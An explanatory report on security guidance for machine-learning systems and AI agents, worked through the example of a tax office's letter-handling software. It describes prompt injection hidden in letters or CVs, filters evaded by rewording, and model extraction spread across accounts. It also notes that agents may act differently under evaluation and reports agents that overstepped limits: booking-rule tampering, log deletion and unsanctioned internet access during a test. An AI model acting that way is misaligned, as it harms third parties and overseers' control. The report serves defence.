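The tax office can control accounts better than most companies because it can tie each online account to a taxpayer's verified identity. Paper letters aren't tied to accounts, but an attacker would have to post a million of them. A public chat page with no login would be much easier to attack. Strict limits can affect honest users, such as an accountancy firm that sends hundreds of letters the day before a deadline. The office could give verified firms a higher limit, but their accounts would then be more useful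 to a thief.

### Detecting unusual behaviour

The NCSC wants developers to define normal inputs early in a project so that they can recognise suspicious ones later. The NSA suggests logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts for patterns such as very frequent or repetitive inputs. For the tax office, a hundred letters that differ by only one word would deserve attention, though they might come either from someone testing the sorting model or from a charity that gave its clients a template.

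Monitoring accounts one by one misses attacks spread across many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested detectors by mixing simulated campaigns into real chatbot traffic. Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none, while one that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) also examines a whole window of traffic instead of single accounts.

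These results are less encouraging for a large service. Attackers made up at least 14 per cent of the accounts in Khilar's main tests, and no detector was usable when they made up 2.5 per cent or less. Honest groups that tested a model from several accounts were flagged about as often as distillers. Khilar concludes that monitoring the content of queries is worth doing but cannot stop every campaign.

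The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. This is troubling because a company could wrongly suspect a customer such as a tax office, whose clerks could then receive slightly worse drafts without warning. An openly blocked request is easier to notice and challenge. An office that relies on a hosted model should therefore regularly send it a fixed set of test letters and compare the answers.

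### Monitoring and taxpayers' privacy

Logs can themselves become a privacy risk. If the tax office logs the full text of 10,000 letters every working day, after a year it has a second copy of about 2.5 million letters. An intruder who steals the log can read them without attacking the model. But without logs, the office may never find out that someone extracted a taxpayer's details through the drafting tool, or whose details they were.

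The office can avoid much of this conflict because its case system already holds the letters. The log can contain a reference to each letter instead of its text:

| Record | Use | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter's reference, time, category and model version | Investigating floods and misrouted letters | Until the appeal period ends |
| Clerk's identity and case number for each draft | Finding staff who look up people without a reason | One year |
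| Text of letters that set off an alarm | Studying possible attacks | 90 days, or until the investigation ends |

The retention periods are a matter of judgement. The NCSC wants logs to support investigations even when nobody notices a compromise immediately, which favours keeping them longer. The NSA recommends backups that nobody can alter, especially for logs. Such backups protect evidence from an intruder but make it harder to delete a taxpayer's details on time. The office could replace taxpayers' names in those backups with pseudonyms and store the list matching pseudonyms to names separately. Pseudonyms offer less protection for a letter's text, since a description of an illness and a small business may identify the writer.

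Comparing accounts is more intrusive, because the software has to analyse what people write. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling users' queries can create significant privacy risks. A commercial AI company facing thousands of fraudulent accounts may have good reason to compare them. The tax office probably does not, since its sorting model reveals little and only identified staff can use the drafting tool. When reviewers need to read a flagged letter, the office should limit who can open it and record why they opened it.

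### Cleaning inputs and recognising unfamiliar ones

Sanitising an input means removing or changing parts of it that could make a model misbehave. The NCSC gives the example of an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image to fool an object-detection model. JPEG compression can sometimes defeat this attack by discarding some of the fine detail it relies on. The tax office could similarly convert letters to plain text, delete invisible characters and limit their length. These steps would not stop a letter that misleads the model with ordinary words, and hidden instructions to an LLM need other defences.

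A rule that strips unusual symbols might damage a foreign name or a bank reference, so the office should keep the original letter and let clerks see it. The NCSC wants people to review filtered material and update the filters when attackers find ways around them.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. One simple method uses the model's highest category probability, and sends the input to a person if that probability is below a threshold. Models are often overconfident, so developers may first apply temperature scaling. They divide each category's raw score zᵢ by a number T, which gives

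pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a model with three categories gives a letter raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The highest probability is 94 per cent with T = 1 and 74 per cent with T = 2. If the threshold is 80 per cent, the letter goes to a clerk only with T = 2. The team can use letters the model was not trained on to choose T so that about 80 per cent of the letters with a confidence of 80 per cent are sorted correctly.

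This method works best on letters that are unusual by accident, such as one in a language the model has never seen. But an attacker can craft a letter that the model sorts wrongly with high confidence. The method can also delay service for people who write in unusual ways, so the office needs enough clerks to handle flagged letters promptly. The office should keep the score and threshold internal, because an attacker could use them to find letters that narrowly escape review.

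### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can inspect its internals and test attacks on a private copy without rate limits or logs. The NSA recommends encrypting stored weights, keeping the keys in a hardware security module (a device designed to protect them), isolating the storage from other systems, and requiring two people to approve access. Encryption protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server may still be able to copy them.

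The tax office's original LLM is publicly available, but the weights of the fine-tuned version may contain details from taxpayers' letters. A staff member who treats both files as "the open model" could expose those details by sharing the wrong one.

### How much to keep secret

The argument for secrecy has five steps:

1. People who know more about a model can build better attacks on it.
2. Publications and detailed outputs give attackers some of that knowledge.
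3. Attackers could not easily get it in another way.
4. Withholding it does less harm than the attacks it would help.
5. The owner should therefore withhold it.

The NCSC warns, for example, that if an organisation reveals which open model it fine-tuned, attackers can develop an attack on another model built from the same one and then use it on the organisation's model. It wants organisations to check marketing material, privacy policies and research papers for such details, and to train non-technical staff to recognise them.

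Attackers may often be able to get the information elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues found models' hidden sizes for a few dollars. The tax office could conceal which LLM it uses, but if there are only ten likely candidates, an attacker can prepare for all ten. The NCSC notes that details of many models in operation may already be public because the research community has a culture of sharing.

Security engineers have long argued that a system should remain safe even if attackers know its design. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883. An enemy might capture the equipment, so only the key should need to be secret. An army can quickly replace a stolen key, but the tax office would have to retrain its model to replace stolen weights, and the new version would probably share many of the old one's weaknesses.

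Models therefore fit the principle badly, because developers don't know how to make one that resists every attacker who has its weights. The system around a model can come closer to meeting it. The tax office should ask what someone with a complete copy of its models could do. If they could only send a letter to the wrong queue or produce a bad draft that a clerk would reject, the system is already fairly safe, and secrecy usefully delays attackers. If they could obtain a refund, the office needs to change the system, because its safety depends on a secret that may not last.

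Secrecy also has drawbacks for defenders. Users learn about a model's limitations from its model card, although attackers can also learn from a warning that the model often misreads handwriting. Published research helps owners find faults they would otherwise miss. Carlini and colleagues argue that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and at about the same time another team discovered the vulnerability they had found.

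Openly downloadable models are the hardest case for the argument. Anyone can search their weights for weaknesses, and the original developer can't withdraw copies after discovering a fault. But independent researchers can study them without a company's permission, and an operator can run them on its own machines and keep sensitive data there. For a tax office, keeping letters away from an outside company may matter more than hiding the original weights from attackers.

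The NCSC tells organisations to balance the benefits of sharing against the risks, and says that sharing designs and research findings can help the whole ML community. The tax office could sensibly keep exact scores, alarm thresholds and fine-tuned weights private, because attackers can use them almost immediately. It could publish the system's purpose, general test results and known limitations, which taxpayers need to judge whether the office is using the system fairly.

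### Reporting vulnerabilities and incidents

An organisation uses a vulnerability disclosure process to tell people where to report a weakness and how it will respond. The NCSC also wants organisations to give researchers consent to look for vulnerabilities and publish them. Without that consent, someone who finds that the tax office's drafting tool reveals old letters may keep quiet for fear of prosecution.

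The 2024 attack is a good example of careful disclosure. Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable, got OpenAI's approval before extracting its weights, and deleted the data afterwards. They published only after defences were in place, and withheld the size of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request.

Suppose a researcher reports a phrase that makes the model send hardship letters to the wrong queue. Retraining the model may take weeks and may not fix the problem. The office could add a temporary rule that sends every letter containing the phrase to a clerk, then agree on a publication date with the researcher. The rule would also catch some harmless letters, but clerks could handle those until the new model is ready.

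The NSA advises operators to have a way to block a suspicious user immediately, or to cut off all incoming connections in a major incident. The tax office can safely cut off all connections only if clerks can take over the sorting. It should decide in advance who may order this, because the person on duty at night might otherwise hesitate to shut down a public service.

The NCSC advises victims to report incidents to the relevant authorities and, where possible, share details with other ML developers. One way to share them is to write a case study for MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks. The tax office could describe how an attacker tested its sorting model with hundreds of similar letters and how staff noticed, but leave out the wording that worked and anything that could identify a taxpayer.

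## Prompt injection and agents

Prompt injection is text that an LLM receives as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a taxpayer could end a letter to the tax office with a sentence telling any software that processes the letter to mark a debt as paid, and input cleaning would not remove that sentence. Security engineers call the injection indirect when the attacker never uses the AI system and only writes something that it will later process. The possible harm depends on what the LLM can do, so the problem has become more serious as organisations have moved from chat tools to agents.

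### One stream of text

To draft a reply, the tax office's software joins its own instructions, s, to the text of the letter, u. The LLM computes the probability of each possible next token given everything so far,

p(next token | s, u).

The instructions and the letter enter this calculation as a single sequence. Training makes the model much more likely to follow s than u, but this is a tendency learned from examples, and an unusual letter may overcome it. Developers can add markers to show where the letter starts and ends, but these are also tokens, so they influence the probabilities and don't enforce anything.

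In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on databases, is dangerous because it suggests the wrong remedy. Many security specialists assume that prompt injection is a new form of SQL injection.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, because the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database can store that text or compare it with other text, but never runs it. A developer who uses parameterised queries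 everywhere prevents SQL injection, whatever visitors type. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of leaks led to better defaults.

LLMs do not separate instructions from data. In one example, a recruiter's system asks an LLM to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it for interview. The model may follow that instruction because it receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's text in the same form.

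Letters to a tax office contain many legitimate requests, such as "please use my new address", that a useful agent would act on, whereas a name typed into a search box should never act as a command. Even if the agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, it would still need to know whether the writer is entitled to what they ask for before deciding which requests to carry out.

The agencies have become more pessimistic over time. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", which would have implied that it could be fixed. David C thinks there is a good chance it will never be fixed in the same way. By September 2026 the Australian position was blunter, as the iTnews headline *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot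 be fixed* shows. The argument from next-token prediction applies to current LLMs. Someone may yet invent an architecture that keeps instructions in a separate channel, but an organisation designing a system now can't count on that.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks it. Suppose the tax office has a printing program that can write to any folder, including the one with payment records. A temporary worker who can't open that folder tells the program to save a document there under the name of an existing record, and the program overwrites the record. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the worker's permissions.

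David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies because no comparable fix makes the model itself reliable. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any tool connected to it. The worst result of an injection is then whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He says the task may not suit an LLM if an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has limited the tools.

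He also recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While an LLM is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A taxpayer can see their own file and ask for a change of address, so an agent reading their letter should be able to do only those two things. The rule is even stricter for paper post because the office doesn't know who wrote the letter.

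Specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend a similar limit, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They advise companies to filter records by the permissions of the employee using the agent before the records reach the model. If a clerk can't open a neighbour's file in the case system, the clerk's agent shouldn't be able to either. Telling the agent in its system prompt to keep the file private is not enough, because someone may write a prompt that gets the agent to disregard that instruction.

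The tax office needs both limits, because a clerk can do many things that a letter-writer can't. While an agent handles a letter for a clerk, its permissions should be

P(agent) = P(clerk) ∩ P(writer) ∩ P(task),

that is, only the actions open to both people and necessary for the task. This can make an agent much less useful. Deciding a penalty appeal requires internal notes and the power to cancel a penalty, which no taxpayer has. Under the formula, an agent that has read the appeal can't make the decision. It can prepare a recommendation, and an official who has checked the facts can then act on it.

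### Why the advice moved away from filtering

Filters scan for hostile instructions and block them before they reach the model. They reduce the number of successful attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording a message to get past them. David C is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases and of products whose sellers say they can "stop" prompt injection. He is more favourable to methods that mark outside text as data, provided nobody treats them as a complete defence.

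Even a very good filter gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. Suppose the tax office's filter and its model's training together stop 99 per cent of hostile letters. If an attacker sends 500 different letters and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer letters. But an agent without permission to change bank accounts can't change one, however many letters the attacker sends.

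A NIST study supports this pessimism about complete protection. Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* reports that NIST wants organisations to test and update their defences continually instead of relying on a fixed set. NIST says the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the leading models, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that model developers still have work to do on prompt injection and on memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious notes in an agent's memory. It points organisations that deploy agents towards established controls that behave the same way every time, such as restricted access and sandboxes (isolated environments in which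 a program can do little harm).

Researchers have proposed designs that go further. In some, one model reads outside text but has no tools, and a second model has tools but never receives the text. This resembles the way a parameterised query keeps data separate from commands, although the first model can still return a false summary. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, from the security company Sophos, describes two such designs as promising but says that no mainstream agent software had adopted them when it was written. The tax office would therefore probably have to build one itself or rely on simpler limits.

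### One hostile letter in three systems

Suppose a tax office receives a letter that contains instructions for its software to record a debt as paid and include another taxpayer's details in the reply. The letter might arrive at any of three stages in the development of the office's letter system.

| System | What the letter could cause | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that only sorts | The letter goes to the wrong queue | The classifier can output only a category |
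| An LLM that drafts | A draft contains false advice or private details | The LLM sees only the open case, and a clerk reviews the draft |
| An agent that sends replies and changes records | The office cancels a debt or sends out private details | Only the agent's permissions and the checks on its actions |

The sorting model only adds up word weights, so it cannot follow instructions. The letter's wording may still cause it to misfile the letter, but a clerk who finds the letter in the wrong queue can forward it. If the office used an LLM to sort, the injection might succeed, but the software could reject any output that wasn't one of the 20 categories, so the result would again be a misfiled letter.

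The drafting model might write that the debt is settled. If the software never gave it access to the other taxpayer's details, it could reveal only those it memorised during fine-tuning. The clerk provides the remaining protection.

The agent can act on the same words before anybody reads them. If it can open any file and send mail, it can look up the other taxpayer and send out their details. If it also keeps notes between cases, a hostile letter could add a false "policy" to those notes that affects replies to other people for weeks. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's technical advice for its own agencies, asks them to define what an agent's memory covers, where each item came from, and when to delete it.

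The letter and the LLM could be identical in the second and third systems. All the additional danger comes from the tools, so a test of the model alone would not detect it.

### The six-agency guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026 ASD, CISA, the NSA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber-security centres published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its own edition in July. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because agents are IT systems and face many of the same threats as other software. They divide the additional risks into five kinds:

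| Risk | What can go wrong | Example at the tax office |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | An agent that answers questions about deadlines can also issue refunds |
| Design and configuration | Permissions are out of date, or systems are poorly separated | An agent keeps its access to a case after the case closes |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to reduce the backlog closes letters unanswered |
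| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a payment and another updates the account |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who is responsible | Four agents handled a case and their logs don't match |

The agencies illustrate the first risk with an agent that manages procurement. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and so gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions trigger no alerts, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agent has become a confused deputy, letting the attacker use its access without breaking into the financial systems directly.

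The five categories overlap. In the agencies' example of a behaviour risk, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which could hide an intrusion. The agent did what the employee asked, but it should not have been able to delete logs for someone who had no right to do so. An organisation that treated this only as bad behaviour might try to train the agent to be more cautious, but removing the permission would be more reliable.

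Structural risk is harder to reduce one agent at a time. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* starts from the premise that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. Errors can grow as they pass from one agent to another. If a tax office and a taxpayer's accountant both use agents, the two agents may exchange hundreds of messages even though the tax office can't control or inspect the accountant's agent.

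The agencies' measures follow the life of the system, with much repetition between stages. The most important are:

| Stage | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Design | Give each agent its own identity, separate different functions, and decide where a person must approve an action |
| Development | Attack the agent in a sandbox, test it with different tools and levels of autonomy, restrict it to approved tools, and build in rollback |
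| Deployment | Begin with little access, make the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain, and isolate high-risk agents |
| Operation | Monitor actions as well as outputs, check permission for every request, and require approval for high-impact steps |

A threat model and good logs support all of these. The logs should record tool calls and retrieved information, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

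### Least privilege, identity and checks at each action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want least privilege for agents to cover time as well as scope, with temporary credentials that expire when the job ends. For example, a tax office's agent that has to correct an address could receive permission to edit one field in one taxpayer's record for five minutes. An attacker who deceived the agent in that time could still do serious harm by entering a false address, because a refund might go there, but couldn't alter the taxpayer's debt or open another record.

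Defining these permissions takes a lot of work. A clerk's job often changes during a case, and an agent with very narrow access will keep stopping to ask for more. Staff then have an incentive to grant it full access at once, as the organisation in the procurement example did "to reduce friction". The office could create a few standard permission sets for common tasks and let the software choose one based on the type of case. The LLM should not choose, because a hostile letter could influence its choice.

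Each agent also needs its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. If the tax office's agent logs in as the clerk it works for, the office can't tell from its records which of them changed a debt. If three agents share one key, the office can't shut out a compromised one without stopping the other two. The agencies advise keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

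Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't prevent a confused deputy. In the procurement example, the logs look legitimate because they correctly name the agent. To investigate such a case, the tax office would need each log entry to identify the letter or person that prompted the action, so that it could search for every action that followed from the hostile letter.

If permissions are checked only when an agent starts, the agent can keep using permissions that have since been revoked. Suppose a manager takes a clerk off a case at noon because the taxpayer is the clerk's cousin. An agent that stored the clerk's permissions at nine o'clock could go on changing the file all afternoon. The agencies want a central service to check identity and permission at every request. This service would be critical because the agents should stop if it fails.

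### Human approval

The agencies want a person to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could manipulate it into treating a large refund as routine.

Requiring approval for every action would remove most of the benefit. If the tax office's agent proposes one action for each of 10,000 letters a day and a clerk spends two minutes checking each, the checking takes 333 hours, or about 44 clerks working seven and a half hours. If only 500 actions a day are high-impact and need approval, six clerks can spend five minutes on each, which gives them more time to notice something wrong. The other 9,500 actions go ahead unchecked, so the office has to be confident that none of them can do serious harm, even in combination. For example,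 an address change and a routine refund a week later may each look harmless, but together they could be a theft.

If the clerk's approval screen shows only the agent's summary, a deceived agent may produce a reassuring one. The screen should take the payee, the amount, and the old and new values directly from the case system and show them beside the original letter.

The agencies also suggest having a second agent check the first, or requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. This works much better if the agents' mistakes are independent. If a hostile letter has a 1 per cent chance of fooling each of two agents independently, it fools both only about once in 10,000 attempts. But if both agents run on the same LLM and read the same letter, whatever fools one will often fool the other, and the chance of fooling both may stay close to 1 per cent. Ordinary software that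 checks whether a refund is going to a verified account is more dependable, because the letter's wording cannot affect it.

### Gradual autonomy and rollback

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to widen an agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it again if the agent fails. A tax office, for example, could begin with an agent that only proposes actions, then let it acknowledge letters, and later let it correct addresses. Before giving the agent each new task, the office would compare its proposals with clerks' decisions.

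A successful trial supports only limited conclusions. If the agent makes no serious errors in 1,000 cases, its true error rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, since an agent with that rate would have a roughly 5 per cent chance, (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, of making none. At 10,000 letters a day, that rate would produce about 30 serious errors daily. The trial also covers only ordinary post. An attacker has little reason to target an agent that can only make suggestions, and may wait until it can issue refunds. The agencies add that LLM agents may behave differently during evaluations. The office therefore needs to count the agent's mistakes and also test it with deliberate attacks before each increase in its powers.

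Rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or undoing what the agent did. If the office saves the old version and its settings, it can restore them in minutes, but the cancelled debts remain cancelled. Reversing the cancellations is much harder because the office needs the previous value of every changed field and a record of which changes came from the agent. It can't recall a posted letter, and it may never recover a refund. Actions like these are the strongest candidates for advance approval, or for a delay during which staff can cancel them.

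A small Australian incident in August 2026 shows how the problem can arise without an attacker. An AI assistant booking gym classes for its user altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent couldn't reverse it. Filters for hostile text would not have helped, because there was no hostile text to catch. A booking system that let customers change only their own entries would have prevented the removal.

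For developers of the most advanced models, the American agencies' October 2026 practices extend preparation for such incidents to model training and evaluation.

### Tools from other suppliers

An agent often uses tools that its operator didn't write, such as a service that looks up postcodes. Each tool is part of the supply chain and brings two additional dangers. First, the agent sends the tool a request and the answer goes into the LLM's input, where any instruction in it can act as an injection. Second, the LLM may choose between tools by reading their descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that it tends to pick those described persuasively. An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a genuine tool's and describe it as the best available.

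The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, regular checks on them, and standard descriptions without persuasive language. The tax office could write its own description for each tool so that suppliers cannot advertise to the model. Fixing the version works well for software that the office runs itself, because the office can compare hashes. A tool that runs on the supplier's servers can change overnight while its address stays the same. For such a tool, the office can restrict what it sends and accepts. A postcode service should receive only the postcode from a letter, and the office's software should discard any reply that isn't a list of addresses.

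### The harness around the model

An LLM by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that turns the text into action. In a typical agent, the harness

1. assembles the instructions, the letter and any notes into a prompt;
2. sends the prompt to the LLM, which returns text that may include a request to use a tool;
3. checks whether the agent may make that request;
4. runs the tool, or refuses;
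5. adds the result to the prompt and returns to step 2 until the task is finished.

Injected text can enter with the letter in step 1 or with a tool's result in step 5. The organisation can stop its consequences at step 3, because the checks there are done by ordinary code that text in the prompt cannot change. If the harness skips this step, the LLM's output can trigger anything the tools are able to do.

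The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the harness as the layer that handles planning, tool use, output checking and coordination between agents. In cyber defence, it found that a good harness could matter as much to performance as the model itself, and that a harness running mid-range models could match the leading models. The harness also affects risk. If the tax office keeps the same LLM but gives it a harness that lets it plan for longer and retry after failures, the agent may be able to do things that earlier tests did not reveal. A model card that records only the weights would not show this change, so the office should version the harness with the model and repeat its tests when either changes.

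According to ASD's summary, the agency followed this in September with guidance on how the harness affects the security, governance and operational risks of agents. iTnews reports that the agency urged organisations to put controls in the harness because they can't fix prompt injection in the model. David C reached the same conclusion for LLM systems in general, and the guidance applies it to a specific piece of software that somebody can own and test. The harness may have bugs of its own, such as a faulty permission check, but engineers can find and repair them.

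### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

The most restrictive advice in the May guidance is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies advise this because security tools and standards for agents are immature, existing tests only partly reflect real conditions, and agents can act faster than people can monitor them. They conclude that organisations should put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until the tools, standards and tests improve.

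Many organisations had already gone further. The agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the guidance came as businesses were racing to adopt agents to automate repetitive tasks. Microsoft uses a system of more than 100 specialised agents for the sensitive work of finding software vulnerabilities, and says the system has helped its researchers find flaws in Windows networking and login components.

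Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* reported in November 2026, citing the government's National AI Centre, that 43 per cent of small Australian businesses used AI but almost none used agents. The advice is easy to follow for a small firm that has yet to start using agents, but much less realistic for a large company that already relies on them.

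Governments have their own reasons for wanting AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, the Australian addendum for public agencies mentions faster, more efficient and more consistent services, especially in high-volume administration. Tax offices do this kind of work, and their delays harm people. A taxpayer who waits four months for a hardship decision may suffer more than one who receives a slightly worse letter the next day.

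Cyber defenders can also argue that attackers will use agents whatever the guidance recommends. In May the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said AI could significantly improve cyber security if organisations kept human oversight, and warned about excessive access and untrusted inputs. In July it encouraged organisations to adopt AI security tools at least as quickly as attackers do. The July advice is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the May advice, because searching a company's own systems for weaknesses involves some of its most sensitive information.

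The May guidance is not entirely consistent either. Its introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks, but its conclusion advises organisations to begin with such tasks, which implies that they may later move on to riskier ones. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would have little purpose if agents did only low-risk tasks. The more workable interpretation is that an agent may help with important work as long as it can't take a harmful or irreversible step alone. An agent could then find a software flaw and propose a repair for an engineer to review.

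The risk of a task depends mainly on what the agent can access, because the task's subject can be misleading. Booking a gym class sounds harmless, but the agent had enough access to take away another customer's place. Similarly, a test is low-risk only if the agent stays within its boundaries. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a more serious case, in which OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face while working on a test of their hacking ability.

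Even on this interpretation, the tax office has good reason to use its LLM only for drafting for now. Letters from the public are sensitive and untrusted, and the office can't choose who writes to it. It could still let an agent acknowledge letters using a fixed text, with no access to the rest of the taxpayer's file. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive process is needed at all. If 1,000 of the day's letters are from people asking when their refund will arrive, the office could show the date in each taxpayer's online account, and many of them would no longer need an answer from a clerk or an agent.

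## From advice to standards and legal duties

A company that gives an AI agent unrestricted access to its payment system is ignoring the advice of six cyber-security agencies, but probably isn't breaking any rule. Governments can turn the same advice into standards or legal duties. These differ in whether anyone can check compliance and in what happens to an organisation that doesn't comply.

| Form | Meaning | Can someone check compliance? | What happens to those who don't comply |
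|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general aim, such as managing data throughout its life | Only by judgement | Nothing directly |
| Guideline | A suggested way to reach the aim | Sometimes, if it names a specific action | Nothing directly |
| Code of practice | A set of actions that a public or professional body expects a group to take | Partly, one action at a time | Nothing if the code is voluntary, though customers may object |
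| Technical standard | Requirements agreed through a recognised standards body | Yes, if there is an agreed way to assess them | They can't truthfully claim to meet the standard, and may lose contracts |
| Control | A specific safeguard in a system or organisation | Yes, by inspecting or testing it | It depends on who demanded the control |
| Legal duty | An obligation under the law | A regulator or court decides | Orders, fines or claims for damages |

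A voluntary standard can become binding without any change to its wording. For example, if the tax office writes one into a supplier's contract, the supplier has a legal duty to follow it.

### How one recommendation hardens

The advice to document a model's training data now exists in nearly all these forms. The NCSC words it most weakly, saying that useful information to track about a model "may include" its training dataset. A tax office that recorded only the dataset's file name could argue that it had followed this advice.

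The UK government's 2025 Code of Practice says developers "shall document" how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The Code is voluntary, and it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation can choose not to follow the Code, but to comply with it, the organisation must meet every "shall" requirement that applies to it.

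The Code uses only "should" for recording the web address and date of collection, so a developer could write "public web pages, 2025" and still meet the requirement, though nobody could use that record to find a poisoned page. The requirement also covers only public data. For its own old letters, the tax office would have to keep an audit trail of how it manages the dataset, but the Code only recommends recording their source.

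The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) kept this wording almost unchanged in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The requirement is firmer mainly because ETSI has a separate specification for assessing whether an organisation meets the standard, so assessors have an agreed basis for asking to see the records.

The tax office could turn the requirement into a control by setting its training software to run only when the dataset's record contains a source, a date and a hash. An assessor could test this in a minute by leaving one field blank.

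The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from and how they obtained and selected it, and to keep the documents for ten years. The Act is not much more precise than the standard, since it requires some of these details only "where relevant". But an authority can demand the documents and penalise a provider that doesn't have them.

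### The UK route

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) began consulting in May 2024 with *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which proposed a voluntary code based on the 2023 international guidelines. DSIT planned to take the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. It hoped developers would use the code to show customers that they took security seriously. DSIT also mentioned its 2018 code for internet-connected consumer devices, which led to legally enforceable security requirements for those products.

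DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Of the 116 who answered the main question, 11 per cent opposed the plan, some because they thought a new standard unnecessary and others because they wanted compulsory requirements immediately. DSIT kept to its voluntary approach because most respondents supported it. In the same document, the technology secretary promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI. These requirements would not cover an organisation such as the tax office.

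Opinion was more divided on whether the draft was detailed enough. Of 107 respondents, 45 per cent said yes, 32 per cent said no and 23 per cent didn't know. DSIT called this a majority in favour, which is true only if the "don't knows" are left out. DSIT declined to add provisions to the Code because it didn't want to be prescriptive. It commissioned a guide instead.

In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos works through four kinds of project: a chatbot that uses another company's LLM, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own LLM, and a small organisation working with an openly available one. One example, a law firm that combines an open LLM with confidential casework, is close to the tax office's situation. He explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. He does not explain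 how to verify compliance, leaving that to standards bodies and the certification industry.

### The European standard

ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted them as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. The deadline did not oblige any company to follow the standard. Two companion documents give implementation examples and an assessment method.

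The standard covers AI models and systems, including generative AI, but is not designed for academics whose systems will never be used outside research. It has 13 principles containing 72 provisions. In the table, a provision counts as required if it contains at least one "shall".

| Stage | Provisions | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 26 | 18 |
| Development | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | 5 | 4 |
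| Maintenance | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 72 | 49 |

Many of the required provisions are ordinary good management. Organisations have to train their staff, keep an inventory of models and data, prepare and test an incident plan, publish a way to report vulnerabilities, and test systems before release. Developers have to publish hashes of any model components they give to others.

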